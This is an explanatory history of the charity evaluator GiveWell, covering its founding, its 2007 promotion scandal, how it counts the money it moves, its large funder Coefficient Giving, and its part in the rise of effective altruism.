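# GiveWell's growth, the money it has moved, and its role in the rise of effective altruism

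## How did a club of eight donors become GiveWell?

GiveWell is an American nonprofit that looks for charities and programmes that save or improve lives at low cost, directs donors' money to them, and publishes its reasoning. Its grants go to global health and development. In 2025 it had four Top Charities, the programmes in which it has most confidence. Two prevent malaria, one supplies vitamin A to children, and one pays parents small sums to have their children vaccinated. By then GiveWell directed more than $400 million a year. It also helped to form effective altruism, the movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good and acts on the result. A project that began inside GiveWell became a separate grantmaker, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and a major funder of AI safety, the research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI.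 GiveWell itself does not fund AI safety.

### The donor club

GiveWell began as a spare-time project of eight friends who worked in finance. They started researching nonprofits in August 2006 because they wanted to give and did not know where, a founding member recalled on the GiveWell blog (2007). Two of them, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, worked at the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates. Each member picked a problem, such as malaria, microfinance or diarrhoeal disease, and asked the charities working on it what they did with the money and what evidence they had that it worked.

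The answers were poor, by the group's own account in its April 2007 business plan, *The Case for the Clear Fund*. When the group asked Save the Children for a more detailed budget, the charity replied that on average 91% of its spending went to programme work. An executive at another large organisation accused Karnofsky of running a scam. The rating site Charity Navigator did little to narrow the field, since 1,277 charities held its highest rating. Private foundations, which had presumably studied some of these questions, refused to share their findings, according to GiveWell's *Our Story*.

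This account comes from a plan the founders wrote to raise money. The plan also contains a less damning explanation for some of the charities' silence. Members who offered larger gifts got quicker and better information, so charities may have been rationing staff time. The founders concluded that they should offer grants to get answers.

### The Clear Fund

The grants were to come from the Clear Fund, which the founders described as the first charitable grantmaker devoted to openness about its decisions. Donors would choose the goal, and charities would apply for the grants. The fund would choose one winner in each category and post everything behind its choice on a public website in time for the December giving season. Winners could spend the money as they liked.

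The plan had seven categories, or "causes". Three concerned Africa: basic needs, epidemic disease and economic opportunity. The other four concerned New York City and ranged from food and shelter to job training. The budget for June to December 2007 was $472,883, including $350,000 for grants ($50,000 per cause) and about $63,000 for salaries.

The founders wanted to reach ordinary donors. According to the plan, Americans gave about $86 billion to health, education and human services in 2006, and about 76% of it came from living individuals. The founders reasoned that even a small improvement in what those people knew could have a greater effect than the largest foundations. They also hoped charities would start to compete on results once donors could see those results.

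Karnofsky left his job that April. Hassenfeld had planned only a leave of absence from August to November, but he stayed at GiveWell. Former coworkers provided about $300,000. By July the plan had shrunk to five causes, grants of $25,000 each and a budget of around $240,000, as Karnofsky (2007) reported in *Go time*. GiveWell's audited *Financial Statements* (2008) show $396,928 in contributions by the end of 2007 and $243,140 in expenses, including $140,000 in grants.

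The new board's chairman, Bob Elliott, had belonged to the original eight, and its treasurer, Greg Jensen, was the founders' former boss and a major donor. Two other members, Tim Ogden and Lucy Bernholz, came from philanthropy.

### Results per dollar

The founders objected to judging charities by the overhead ratio, the share of spending that goes to administration. A low ratio doesn't show whether the rest of the money helps anyone. The founders wanted to measure results per dollar instead. For epidemic disease, the plan's ideal measure was the number of people alive and functioning whom disease would otherwise have killed or debilitated.

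A donor needs to know what the next dollar will do, which can differ from the average number of lives a charity saves per dollar. A charity that has already paid its fixed costs may be able to expand cheaply. One that pays local doctors may have run out of doctors to hire, in which case more money would not help. GiveWell came to call the amount of additional money a charity could use well its "room for more funding". Estimates like these depend heavily on judgement, so the founders published their sources and reasoning so that anyone could object.

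At first, the founders compared charities only within a cause and left the choice between causes to the donor, because donors would disagree about how many jobs are worth one life. GiveWell now scores very different programmes against a single fixed benchmark, which it originally took from its estimate of the good done by giving cash to very poor households. A grant must be expected to do at least a certain multiple of that good per dollar, called the cost-effectiveness threshold.

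In a hypothetical example, Charity A spends 5% of its income on administration and averts one death for every $10,000 it receives, while Charity B spends 25% and averts one for every $2,500. A has lower overhead, but a $100,000 donation would avert 10 deaths if given to A and 40 if given to B.

Suppose B has only enough nurses to use another $50,000 well. That sum would avert 20 deaths, and the second $50,000 would do more good at A, where it would avert 5. If $25,000 in cash handouts does as much good as averting one death, A scores 2.5 times the benchmark and B scores 10 times. With a threshold of 8 times, a grantmaker would give B its $50,000 and keep the rest until it found something better than A.

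### The first grants

In GiveWell's first year, the founders went through the tax returns of 3,502 organisations, invited 248 to apply and received 136 applications, according to its *Year 1* review of June 2008. The work took about twice as long as they had planned, and they did not pay two of the five grants until March 2008. They also rated how much their research had added in each cause.

| Cause | Winner | Value added, by GiveWell's own rating |
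|---|---|---|
| Saving lives in Africa | Population Services International | High |
| Global poverty | Opportunity International | Low |
| Early childhood care | Nurse-Family Partnership | High |
| School education | Knowledge is Power Program (KIPP) | Medium |
| Employment help in New York | The HOPE Program | Low |

A common weakness was the lack of a comparison group. The East Harlem Tutorial Program, for instance, ran a two-week summer course for young teenagers and could report how many later applied to college. But teenagers who sign up for summer lessons are probably already keener on school than their peers, so the number is weak evidence that the course helped.

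The founders found cost per life saved harder to use than they had hoped. In December 2007 they told the board that their top charity for saving lives in Africa saved three to four times as many lives as the runner-up for the same money. Six months later they conceded that the charities' activities differed too much for this kind of comparison to determine their choice, and that even within a single cause they had chosen charities largely on intuitive arguments.

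The rule of one grant per cause was also a problem. The board had high confidence in two applicants working to save lives and very low confidence in every applicant in global poverty, but each cause received one grant of the same size, so one of the two strong charities got nothing.

### Promotion under false names

In mid-December 2007, the founders told the board in GiveWell's *2007 Progress Report* that journalists had taken an interest but donors had not. They could trace four donations, worth $361 in total. They planned, among other steps, to "pursue blog coverage aggressively". A New York Times feature and a CNBC interview soon followed, and GiveWell (2007) celebrated them on its blog.

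On 30 December Karnofsky, under the name "geremiah", asked the users of Ask MetaFilter, the question-and-answer section of a community website, where he should donate. He answered from a second account with a link to GiveWell, then marked that answer as the best from the geremiah account. An administrator recognised the deception and said so publicly. According to Createquity (2008), a blog that followed the affair from outside, MetaFilter members then found similar posts elsewhere, filled GiveWell's blog with hostile comments and wrote to the reporters who had praised GiveWell.

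The full list that GiveWell later published includes fourteen comments that the founders posted under their real names without making their connection to GiveWell clear. Karnofsky had also sent ten emails to bloggers in a staff member's name, posing as an admirer with no connection to GiveWell. Hassenfeld had recommended GiveWell on a Minneapolis site under his girlfriend's name, "Talia", and did not tell the board until the following week.

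Karnofsky apologised at once. The board held an emergency meeting and called the deception "indefensible" in a statement published by GiveWell (2008). It removed Karnofsky as executive director and made him a programme officer, while Hassenfeld kept his post. Each paid a fine of $5,000, according to a question-and-answer page from GiveWell. Although GiveWell was devoted to openness, the board did not at first disclose the amount of Karnofsky's fine, as readers quickly pointed out. The board also promised to require staff and directors to disclose their affiliation, offered refunds to everyone who had given since 1 December, and put a recording of its meeting online.

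Some readers thought this was not enough and wanted Karnofsky to leave. Another wanted an apology to the charities he had disparaged in the same posts, including Heifer International and Charity Navigator. The board had not been especially alert. Critics quoted Ogden's admission that he had earlier seen comments in which Karnofsky did not disclose his connection to GiveWell, and had not thought them a problem.

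By July 2008 GiveWell's website had a page called "Our Shortcomings", which grew into the list of mistakes that GiveWell still keeps. An older version of the list puts the December promotion first among the major issues. GiveWell's openness predated the scandal. The founders had published recordings of board meetings from the start, and in the 2007 plan they had complained that charities hide their failures. But GiveWell devoted a page to its own failures only after the scandal. Most of the later entries concern more ordinary problems, such as missed deadlines and a star-rating system that misled readers.

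MetaFilter's members were still divided three years later. In the discussion *Is Givewell still on MeFi's black list?* (2011), a moderator wrote that staff examined any links to GiveWell "very very closely". One member had found GiveWell's mistakes page more self-critical than expected. Another had assumed that GiveWell was burying the scandal under trivial errors. A third, lesli212, noticed that GiveWell now listed its burdensome grant applications as a mistake. lesli212 took this as a sign that the founders had matured, because they had once seemed unable to hear that criticism.

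### The turn to global health

After informal talks with GiveWell's founders in December 2007, the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation funded the organisation from 2008 until 2014. The support came through a programme that aimed to have good information influence a tenth of individual giving in the United States by 2015. Karnofsky later called this support crucial in the years when GiveWell was little known and controversial.

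The founders spent the summer of 2008 trying to raise money for the charities they recommended, with little success. GiveWell's *Overview of progress and new evidence since 6/19/2008* describes their 78 pitch meetings. Of 13 people thought to give more than $100,000 a year, 12 declined to pledge, most often because they trusted their own ability to find good charities. Each hour spent on this group raised less than $200, compared with about $5,000 for each hour spent on people who had found GiveWell by themselves.

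In November the founders reversed their priorities and put research ahead of fundraising. They now aimed to serve donors who, much like the original eight, gave moderate sums, had no deep ties to philanthropy and wanted someone else to do the research.

They also changed how they did research. They would start from independent studies, identify programmes that worked, and then look for charities that ran them, instead of waiting for charities to make their case in applications. The first bednet grant had already exposed the weakness of the old method. GiveWell told its readers that soon after it paid Population Services International, a staff member met someone who doubted that bednets worked at all and who produced a paper on the question.

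GiveWell started from the literature, which probably favoured global health, because researchers had already estimated the burden of many diseases and the effect of many treatments. Its next big report, in 2009, covered international aid. Strength of evidence cannot fully explain the shift, since Nurse-Family Partnership, an American programme, had some of the best evidence. Cost mattered too. Erich Riesenberg, a sharp early critic, complained on GiveWell's blog that the group's only finding in 2007 was that saving a life in Africa costs less than helping a New Yorker find work, which he called "common sense".

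GiveWell tried American causes once more, spending most of 2010 on a report about equality of opportunity that the founders later considered a poor use of effort. They had written it for donors who cared about the subject, not because they thought it was among the best places to give. Meanwhile, most of the money moved, the donations GiveWell could confidently trace to its recommendations, was going to the top charities in its top-rated causes.

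In its review of 2010, GiveWell decided to stop covering causes it did not find promising. By then, its biggest problem was that it had not found enough outstanding charities to absorb much more money.

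## How much money has GiveWell moved, and who gave it?

In 2010, by GiveWell's count, donors gave $1.5 million to the charities it recommended. In 2025 GiveWell directed $427 million, and it expected to approach or pass $1 billion in 2026. Its totals more than doubled in 2021 but later fell, and the amount it directed in 2025 was still below the 2021 level. GiveWell also changed what it counts over these years, so the table lists each measure separately.

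| Metrics year | Money moved ($ million) | Funds raised ($ million) | Funds directed ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1.5 | | |
| 2011 | 5.3 | | |
| 2013 | 17.5 | | |
| 2014 | 27.8 | | |
| 2015–2017 | about 43 a year* | | |
| 2018 | 141 | 151 | |
| 2019 | 152 | 179 | |
| 2020 | 244 | 293 | 252† |
| 2021 | measure dropped | 595 | 529† |
| 2022 | | 205* | |
| 2023 | | 214* | |
| 2024 | | 415 | 397 |
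| 2025 | | 616 | 427 |

\* These totals are partial. The 2015–2017 figure excludes Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The 2022 and 2023 figures cover only donations that passed through GiveWell's own accounts and exclude Open Philanthropy's commitments.
† This figure includes GiveWell's operating costs.

A metrics year runs from 1 February to 31 January. Many people donate in late December and early January, and a calendar year would split that giving season between two reports.

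### What GiveWell counts

Until 2020, GiveWell's headline measure was "money moved". Under its rules for 2019, a gift counted if the donor sent it through GiveWell for a recommended charity, gave directly to the charity and reported that GiveWell was the reason, or gave through another group that relied on GiveWell's research. GiveWell's own running costs did not count. From 2018 the total included Incubation Grants, which went to organisations that might become Top Charities, so earlier totals are not quite comparable.

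These rules left out some money that GiveWell may have influenced. In 2019, donors whose reasons for giving were unknown gave $12.2 million to the Against Malaria Foundation, which supplies bednets, and $27.3 million to GiveDirectly, which hands out cash. GiveWell guessed that it had influenced 69% of the first amount and 35% of the second, about $18 million in total, but excluded this from its headline figure of $152 million.

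Since its 2021 report, GiveWell has published two measures instead. "Funds raised" is the amount donors gave or committed in a year through GiveWell or on its recommendation, including money for GiveWell's own costs. "Funds directed" is the amount committed to charities and programmes in a year, regardless of when the money came in.

GiveWell has published figures for 2020 of $244 million moved, $293 million raised and $252 million directed. It calculated the amount directed by adding about $9 million of operating costs to the money moved. The amount raised is higher mainly because GiveWell received $43.6 million in unrestricted donations that year, far more than it needed for operating costs, and had not yet granted the surplus.

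Unrestricted donations were the main reason for the change. In January 2020 a donor gave GiveWell $8 million to use as it liked. That August the board voted to keep most of it for operating costs and pass $1.7 million to Top Charities. GiveWell counted the $1.7 million as money moved in 2020, although it had arrived in the 2019 metrics year. In other cases GiveWell counted donations in the year they arrived, even if it granted them the following year. According to GiveWell's *Board Review Questions* (2021), one board member thought that a change to a core public measure deserved a "more than perfunctory" blog post. GiveWell replied that it didn't expect much public interest.

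Even the new measures changed at first. In November 2021 GiveWell told its board that it had raised about $268 million in 2020. Four months later Arjmand and Hassenfeld (2022), in *Outreach Update for Board*, put the figure at $236 million, partly because they left out charities that GiveWell no longer actively funded. The published figure is $293 million. GiveWell has also changed its definition of funds directed to leave out operating costs, which made up $11 million of the original 2021 total. Without them, it directed $518 million in 2021 and about 18% less in 2025.

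In 2025 GiveWell raised $189 million more than it directed, mostly because of timing. According to its *Metrics Report 2025*, GiveWell now tries to start each year with enough money for all of that year's grants. It began 2025 with $413 million in hand or pledged, which covered nearly everything it approved, so most of what it raised during the year was for later grants. Another $23 million went to operating costs. Neither the amount raised nor the amount directed measures what charities received that year, because GiveWell counts a multi-year grant in full when it commits the money, and some grants depend on conditions that charities may not meet.

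GiveWell tracked the money it moved so closely because large totals helped persuade charities to cooperate. Holden Karnofsky explained this to Jeff Kaufman, a donor who wrote it up in *GiveWell and Money Moved* (2012). Unlike a restaurant critic, who can turn up unannounced, a charity evaluator needs data that only the charity has, and it intends to publish the charity's failings. Charities are much more willing to cooperate if a good review has already brought another charity more than $1 million. This is also why GiveWell urged people to donate through its website, where it could count the gifts.

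By 2021, GiveWell told its board, Top Charities were coming forward with plans to expand because they knew GiveWell could pay for them. This eased the shortage of outstanding charities that GiveWell had faced in 2010, although it took years. An organisation that ran on $1 million might manage $100 million a decade later, but it could not have grown that much in one year.

### Who gives

Almost three quarters of the money donated through GiveWell in 2025 came from 39 donors. The table groups donors by how much each gave that year. It leaves out $19 million from anonymous donors and almost all of Coefficient Giving's money.

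| Amount given in 2025 | Donors | Total |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million or more | 39 | $359.7 million |
| $100,000 to $999,999 | 176 | $39.8 million |
| $10,000 to $99,999 | 1,927 | $45.1 million |
| $1,000 to $9,999 | 9,703 | $26.5 million |
| $100 to $999 | 16,187 | $5.7 million |
| Under $100 | 7,066 | $0.3 million |

GiveWell's founders set out to reach ordinary donors. In 2025, about 23,000 people gave less than $1,000 each, and their gifts made up just over 1% of the $496 million.

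GiveWell has always relied on larger gifts. GiveWell reported that in 2011, leaving out Good Ventures, 55 donors of $10,000 or more gave 70% of the money moved. They were mostly young for major donors and worked in finance or technology, much like the original eight. But the largest donors matter more than they used to. In 2019, people who gave $1 million or more supplied 29% of the money that GiveWell could trace to individual donors. In 2025, donations through GiveWell rose by $240 million, and $208 million of the increase came from this group.

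The number of identified donors fell from 41,862 in 2021 to 30,777 in 2024, then rose to 35,098 in 2025. GiveWell took in more than twice as much through its own accounts in 2025 as in 2021, but from fewer identified donors. Most of the 2025 increase came from returning donors, who gave $444 million that year, while new donors gave $37 million.

Donations through GiveWell grew by $104 million in 2021, and $53 million of that came from one donor, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Arjmand and Hassenfeld could trace only about $10 million of the rest to particular fundraising efforts, such as advertisements, press coverage and direct requests. Podcast advertising brought in $1.8 million for $1.2 million spent in late 2021, while a year earlier it had raised the same amount for $450,000. An experiment with direct mail cost $190,000 and raised $40,000. Arjmand and Hassenfeld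 thought that most of the remaining growth came from GiveWell's reputation and a growing interest in effective giving, though neither is easy to measure.

GiveWell covers at most 20% of its operating costs with any one donor's money, to protect its independence. It has no such limit for grants.

### The largest funder

Good Ventures and its adviser Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) have been the largest source of money for GiveWell's recommendations. The totals here exclude their other grants. In 2014, for example, GiveWell separately reported another $8.1 million in grants that Good Ventures made on the advice of the Open Philanthropy Project.

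Good Ventures supplied about a third of the 2011 total, some of it for GiveWell Labs, GiveWell's new arm for considering giving opportunities in any field. By 2013, Good Ventures' share was just over half. Then the foundation's priorities changed, and by early 2018 Open Philanthropy had decided to put most of its money into fields outside global health. Giving from GiveWell's other donors had also stopped growing, so GiveWell decided to build a fundraising team, with a goal of raising $100 million a year from donors other than Good Ventures.

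Open Philanthropy soon increased its support again, from $100 million in 2020 to $300 million in 2021, about half of everything GiveWell raised that year. It intended to give $500 million a year in 2022 and 2023. But by October 2023, it planned to give GiveWell's recommendations only $300 million over three years, or $100 million a year. That $100 million was 16% of the funds GiveWell raised in 2025.

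In December 2025 Coefficient Giving, as it was now called, committed $175 million for 2026. In July 2026 it raised this to $1 billion, nearly as much as it had committed over the previous decade. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) describes the increase as "a one-off surge rather than a new steady state". Four months later Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced another $1.5 billion for GiveWell's core grants in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria across 2027 and 2028. This brought the total for the three years to $4.5 billion.

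These swings come partly from how Coefficient Giving allocates its money. It tries to make its last dollar do equal good everywhere in its global health work, so it compares GiveWell's threshold with its own. In July 2026 it halved the return it requires, so a health grant now has to save a year of healthy life for about $100, which it equates to roughly 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark. GiveWell's programmes can absorb a lot of money before their returns drop much, so a small change in Coefficient Giving's standard moves a large sum towards or away from GiveWell.

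Coefficient Giving lowered its standard because it expects Good Ventures and other funders to have much more to give in the coming years, partly from wealth created by AI. If so, the cheapest ways to save lives will become scarcer, so it makes sense to spend earlier. Charities also need time to hire and plan before they can use larger sums. Coefficient Giving concedes that the expected money depends on very volatile assets and may never appear.

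Committed money also still has to be granted. By 30 November 2026 Coefficient Giving had funded 30 of GiveWell's recommendations that year, for about $373 million. It has usually paid charities directly and kept the right to refuse a recommendation, but it will give the $2 billion for malaria to GiveWell, which will make the grants itself.

### The expansion of 2025 and 2026

GiveWell was already growing before the $1 billion arrived. Early in 2025, governments froze or ended many foreign aid projects. GiveWell approved 25 grants that year, worth $53 million in total, to meet urgent needs left by the cuts. More than half of the money was for malaria prevention. These grants made up an eighth of the money GiveWell directed in 2025, although the cuts also affected many of its other programmes.

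A larger staff allowed GiveWell to examine more proposals. According to GiveWell (2026), its research team grew from 38 to 85 people in about two years. GiveWell made 128 grants and supported 67 organisations in 2025, up from 55 grants and 34 organisations in 2024.

Early in 2026, GiveWell also lowered its cost-effectiveness threshold to 6 times the benchmark, from the 8 times it had set in November 2025. It aims for a threshold at which it can fund every qualifying programme it finds, so it lowers the threshold when it expects more money. GiveWell estimated in *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) that the change would add around $90 million in grants during 2026.

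In 2025, most of the money went outside the Top Charities for the first time. The amount was $303 million, or 71% of the total, up from $95 million the year before. GiveWell attributes this to the Top Charities' needs that year and says its opinion of them has not changed. The figures also overstate the shift, because GiveWell classes bednets as a Top Charity programme when the Against Malaria Foundation supplies them, but not when Malaria Consortium does. Malaria Consortium was the largest recipient in the "other" group, receiving $63 million to distribute bednets, mostly in four Nigerian states. Some of the $303 million did go to newer fields, such as water treatment, family planning and syphilis screening.

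GiveWell's 2026 grants are much larger. GiveWell (2026) calls its $276 million grant to the Against Malaria Foundation its largest ever. Coefficient Giving helped to fund the grant, which pays for 92 million nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo from 2027 to 2029, at about $3 each including distribution. The international vaccine alliance Gavi (2026) announced up to $214 million from GiveWell for its malaria vaccine programme.

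GiveWell has also partnered with the Global Fund, the largest international funder of malaria programmes. Their Malaria Impact Accelerator will focus on a few countries with many malaria deaths and support only programmes that meet GiveWell's threshold. The Global Fund (2026) announced nearly $55 million in initial funding and expected its board to approve it in mid-December.

By July GiveWell had committed over $400 million for the year, which made its forecast of about $1 billion plausible. But it had set a similar goal in 2021, to direct around $1 billion a year by 2025, and reached less than half of that.

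### Would donors have given the money anyway?

The totals show how much money followed GiveWell's advice, but not how much of it donors would have given to charity without GiveWell. In GiveWell's survey of major donors for 2011, about two thirds of the money had previously gone to other organisations, most often international ones, and the rest came from people who were just beginning to give. The survey covered only the major donors who replied, in a year when GiveWell moved $5.3 million, so it is a weak guide to the hundreds of millions that came later.

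Redirected money can still do a lot of good. In the earlier example, Charity A averts one death for every $10,000 and Charity B one for every $2,500. If a donor moves $50,000 from A to B, the gift averts 20 deaths instead of 5, and GiveWell can take credit for the difference of 15. If the donor would otherwise have spent the money on a boat, GiveWell can take credit for all 20, although the money moved is $50,000 in both cases.

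In its 2019 report, GiveWell said that most gifts resulted from many influences, and it did not try to estimate what would have happened if it had never existed. It also counted $10.8 million that other groups had raised for its recommended charities. Those groups had found the donors, but GiveWell believed its research was the only basis for their recommendations.

The problem is greatest with Coefficient Giving, which would almost certainly have spent its money on something anyway. It tries to divide its grants so that the last dollar given to GiveWell's programmes does about as much good as the last dollar given to its other global health work. If it succeeds, moving the last million dollars from that other work to GiveWell's programmes does almost no extra good. GiveWell's influence on the earlier millions could be large, since Coefficient Giving says it relies on GiveWell to spend quickly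 without hiring a big staff.

### Does a large funder displace small donors?

Suppose a charity can use $50,000, and a foundation has promised to cover whatever other donors don't. If a small donor gives $10,000, the foundation pays $40,000 instead of $50,000, and the charity still gets $50,000. The donor has in effect paid for whatever the foundation does with the $10,000 it saved. If the foundation instead fixes its share at $30,000 in advance, the donor's gift adds $10,000 to what the charity receives.

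Good Ventures has left part of the Top Charities' funding gaps for other donors to fill. In late 2017 those charities could use more money than GiveWell's donors were providing, while Open Philanthropy was moving most of its giving to other fields. Critics objected that such a rich foundation could have closed the gaps itself, and that GiveWell was asking people with far less money to fund what its largest supporter had chosen not to.

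GiveWell replies that the gaps are real and that other donors' gifts help to fill them. After the $1 billion commitment, it wrote that near-term needs still far exceeded the money it expected to raise, and it promised to tell donors if it ever had so much funding that they had better options. Reid likewise expects that GiveWell will still lack money for good programmes after the further $3.5 billion.

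This answers the worry that small gifts are useless, though they could still displace some of Coefficient Giving's funding. Coefficient Giving fixes its commitments in advance, so a gift made this year probably adds to what GiveWell can grant. However, it reviews GiveWell's threshold when it sets the next commitment, so if other donors give more and the threshold falls, it has a reason to send some of its money elsewhere. That money would still go to global health work that Coefficient Giving considers about equally good, so the small donor's gift would not be wasted.

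The large commitments have a more direct drawback for small donors. When the threshold fell from 8 to 6 times the benchmark, a dollar spent on the weakest programme GiveWell would fund did a quarter less good. Coefficient Giving calls it "perfectly rational" for some donors to look elsewhere as a result, but thinks they should not overreact.

GiveWell can displace other funders too. When it pays for nets, a government or aid agency may spend its own money on something else. In 2021 GiveWell told its board that this concern was becoming more important as GiveWell grew. The partnership with the Global Fund makes displacement harder to avoid, because GiveWell is now adding money to the budget of the biggest funder in the field.

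### Dollars and lives

GiveWell's dollar totals record gifts and commitments, whereas its figure of "an additional 86,000 lives" that will be saved by the programmes it funded in 2025 (GiveWell, 2026) is a forecast from a model. GiveWell published it before much of the work had happened. The estimate is meant to exclude people who would have survived without the programmes, but nobody can directly observe who those people are.

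The 86,000 figure covers only grants whose main purpose was to reduce deaths, while the $427 million also includes research and programmes that mainly raise incomes or improve health in other ways. Dividing $427 million by 86,000 gives about $5,000, but this is therefore not what GiveWell paid to save a life.

In 2015 a reader of GiveWell's blog asked what each dollar of its expenses achieved. A staff member estimated that the money GiveWell had moved to charities in 2014 might do as much good as saving about 6,000 lives, and called the uncertainty "extremely high". GiveWell's own effect would be that figure minus the good the same donors would have done anyway, which GiveWell had not estimated.

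## What part did GiveWell play in forming effective altruism?

GiveWell was already recommending charities in 2007, four years before a group in Oxford settled on the name "effective altruism". In March 2012, Jeff Kaufman, the donor who had written about GiveWell's money moved, was still asking his readers what to call the movement. His post *A Name for a Movement?* lists eight candidates, including "smart giving" and "optimal philanthropy", and includes GiveWell among the movement's groups.

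Kaufman described his own route to effective altruism in *My Effective Altruism Timeline* (2013). At the end of 2008 he read an essay by the philosopher Peter Singer and decided to start giving, and a few months later he sent his first donation to Oxfam. His partner Julia found GiveWell's website in June 2009. Kaufman wasn't persuaded, because he thought nobody could calculate the cost per life saved of education or agricultural research. A year later he met Jonah Sinick, a future GiveWell volunteer, at a wedding, and Sinick argued for GiveWell's approach. In early 2012 the couple began giving to GiveWell's top charity.

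Sinick also introduced them to Dario Amodei, now head of the AI company Anthropic, who was trying to build a community of such donors in 2010. The idea "felt off" to Kaufman at the time. He later wrote that in mid-2011 "GiveWell was the center of the smart-giving movement".

### Peter Singer

The essay that moved Kaufman, Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), argues from the case of a child drowning in a shallow pond. Almost everyone agrees that a passer-by should wade in, even if it ruins their shoes, because a life is worth more than shoes. The same reasoning applies if a donation of about the price of the shoes would save a child from famine or disease abroad. Singer argues that distance makes no moral difference, since aid organisations can act where the donor can't.

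Singer's argument depends on the factual claim that a donation would save someone. The passer-by sees the child come out of the water, but a donor doesn't see the result of a donation, and GiveWell's founders had found in 2006 that charities could rarely show what donations achieved. GiveWell gave donors the name of a charity and an estimate of what a donation to it would achieve. Singer drew on GiveWell's work in his book *The Life You Can Save* (2009).

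Singer in turn gave GiveWell an audience. Before 2017, GiveWell did little outreach beyond running a website, placing Google ads, answering journalists and getting to know large donors. In early 2013 Singer recorded a TED talk, "The Why and How of Effective Altruism", which went online in May and had almost 700,000 views by the following January. GiveWell's number of small donors grew slightly faster than usual in the first quarter of 2013 and much faster in the second. Over the first nine months, it had 2,460 more small donors than in the same months of 2012, compared with an increase of 813 the year before. The timing is consistent with an effect from the talk, but the donor counts don't show how much of the growth was due to other publicity.

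### Giving What We Can

GiveWell advised donors on where to give, while members of Giving What We Can promised at least 10% of their income to whichever organisations could best use it to fight poverty in developing countries. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, first proposed the society in 2007 on Felicifia, an online forum for utilitarians, who hold that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being. He formally launched it with another philosopher, Will MacAskill, in November 2009. It had 23 members at the launch, and *When Did EA Start?* gives 30 as the number who joined that month.

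The next table compares its growth with GiveWell's. The GiveWell columns leave out Good Ventures.

| Year | New members, Giving What We Can | Members at year's end | GiveWell donors | GiveWell money moved ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 37 | 73 | 663 | 1.4 |
| 2011 | 107 | 180 | 2,161 | 3.6 |
| 2012 | 107 | 287 | 3,899 | 5.8 |
| 2013 | 120 | 407 | | |

Giving What We Can recruited about the same number of people each year after 2010, even though it hired its first paid staff in 2012. The money GiveWell moved also rose steadily, by about $2.2 million a year, until the jump in small donors in 2013.

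However, the columns measure different things. Members have promised to keep giving, so even steady recruitment increases the total they give each year, while GiveWell has to persuade its donors to give again every year. By early 2014, Giving What We Can's members had pledged more than $160 million, but most of that was money they would earn and give over the coming decades.

### The Centre for Effective Altruism

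In 2011 MacAskill and Ben Todd, another Oxford student, started 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do a lot of good. Neither it nor Giving What We Can could easily employ anyone without a legal charity behind it, so the two organizations decided to set one up together. They also wanted a name for the people they were trying to recruit, whom they usually called "super-hardcore do-gooders" as a joke.

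Seventeen people, all involved in the new organisation, voted on its name on 3 December 2011, according to MacAskill's *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019). Some preferred "rational altruism" or "strategic altruism", but the Centre for Effective Altruism won clearly. According to Gleiberman's *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (2023), company records date the organisation's launch to February 2012, which is why some histories give 2011 as the founding date and others 2012.

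The phrase "effective altruism" had already appeared on a futurist website in 2003. GiveWell kept using "rational altruism" for a while after the vote. "Effective altruism" spread when 80,000 Hours adopted it and Singer put it in the title of his talk.

The founders chose the name with care, and MacAskill recalls that they were beginning to see the importance of good marketing. A critic cites this recollection in a warning about the movement's "brand-management", published in Salon (2022). But the founders can hardly have planned the brand it became, because they intended the Centre to be a legal shell with no public presence, and MacAskill thought the idea too abstract to catch on.

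### The deworming error

GiveWell and the Oxford group also used some of the same research, including *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, a major report funded by the Gates Foundation. The report put the cost of treating intestinal worms at $3.41 per disability-adjusted life year (roughly a year of healthy life), which made deworming the second cheapest of the health measures it covered. GiveWell and Giving What We Can had both cited the figure.

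In September 2011 GiveWell published *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming*. After months of correspondence with six scholars, GiveWell had obtained the original spreadsheet and found five errors in the calculation. Correcting them raised the estimated cost to $326.43, nearly 100 times the published figure.

Almost all of the supposed benefit came from curing one symptom, mental impairment caused by roundworm. In Latin America, 4,506 of every 100,000 children aged 5 to 14 were at risk of it, and about 5% of those at risk had it, or 0.23% of all children that age. The spreadsheet counted every child at risk as impaired. It also applied the number of cases expected among a million children to a group of 208,530. Together these mistakes raised the rate to about 22%.

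The severity was wrong too. On a scale where 0 is full health and 1 is death, the impairment should have scored 0.024, but an official list had swapped two entries and gave it 0.463. GiveWell calculated that if 22% of the region's 110 million children in that age group had a condition this severe, they would lose 11.2 million years of healthy life to roundworm annually, compared with the official estimate of 31,000.

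GiveWell thought the corrected figure was too harsh, partly because the calculation ignored lasting harm from worms. Its own best estimate was $30 to $80.

Giving What We Can had recommended deworming charities since 2010, and two of its leading members replied under GiveWell's post. MacAskill, then called Will Crouch, wrote that he had regarded the report as authoritative but no longer did. He thought the mistake showed a need for more research on cost-effectiveness, and worried that people would conclude such estimates were useless. Nick Beckstead, who had helped start Giving What We Can's first American chapter, still wanted to give the report's other figures some weight. He was 90% confident that simple errors had not made another highly rated estimate wrong by a factor of 100, and 70% confident that they had not made it wrong by a factor of 10.

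A GiveWell staff member answered that this was less reassuring than it sounded. About 97% of the report's estimates were within a factor of 100 of the average, and 69% were within a factor of 10. If errors were as common as Beckstead allowed, they could explain all the differences between health programmes, and the ranking might be meaningless.

GiveWell concluded that explicit estimates should play only a small part in its choice between top charities. It has since moved much closer to MacAskill's view by requiring every grant to meet a cost-effectiveness threshold. Even after the correction, GiveWell itself recommended, by the end of 2013, both deworming charities that Giving What We Can had backed since 2010. Giving What We Can later relied on GiveWell's research, and it now also reviews charity evaluators.

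### "Proud to be part of" the movement

In August 2013 Karnofsky wrote in GiveWell's *Effective altruism* that the organization was proud to be part of the "nascent" movement. To him, effective altruism meant being willing to work on any cause and treating every belief as open to revision.

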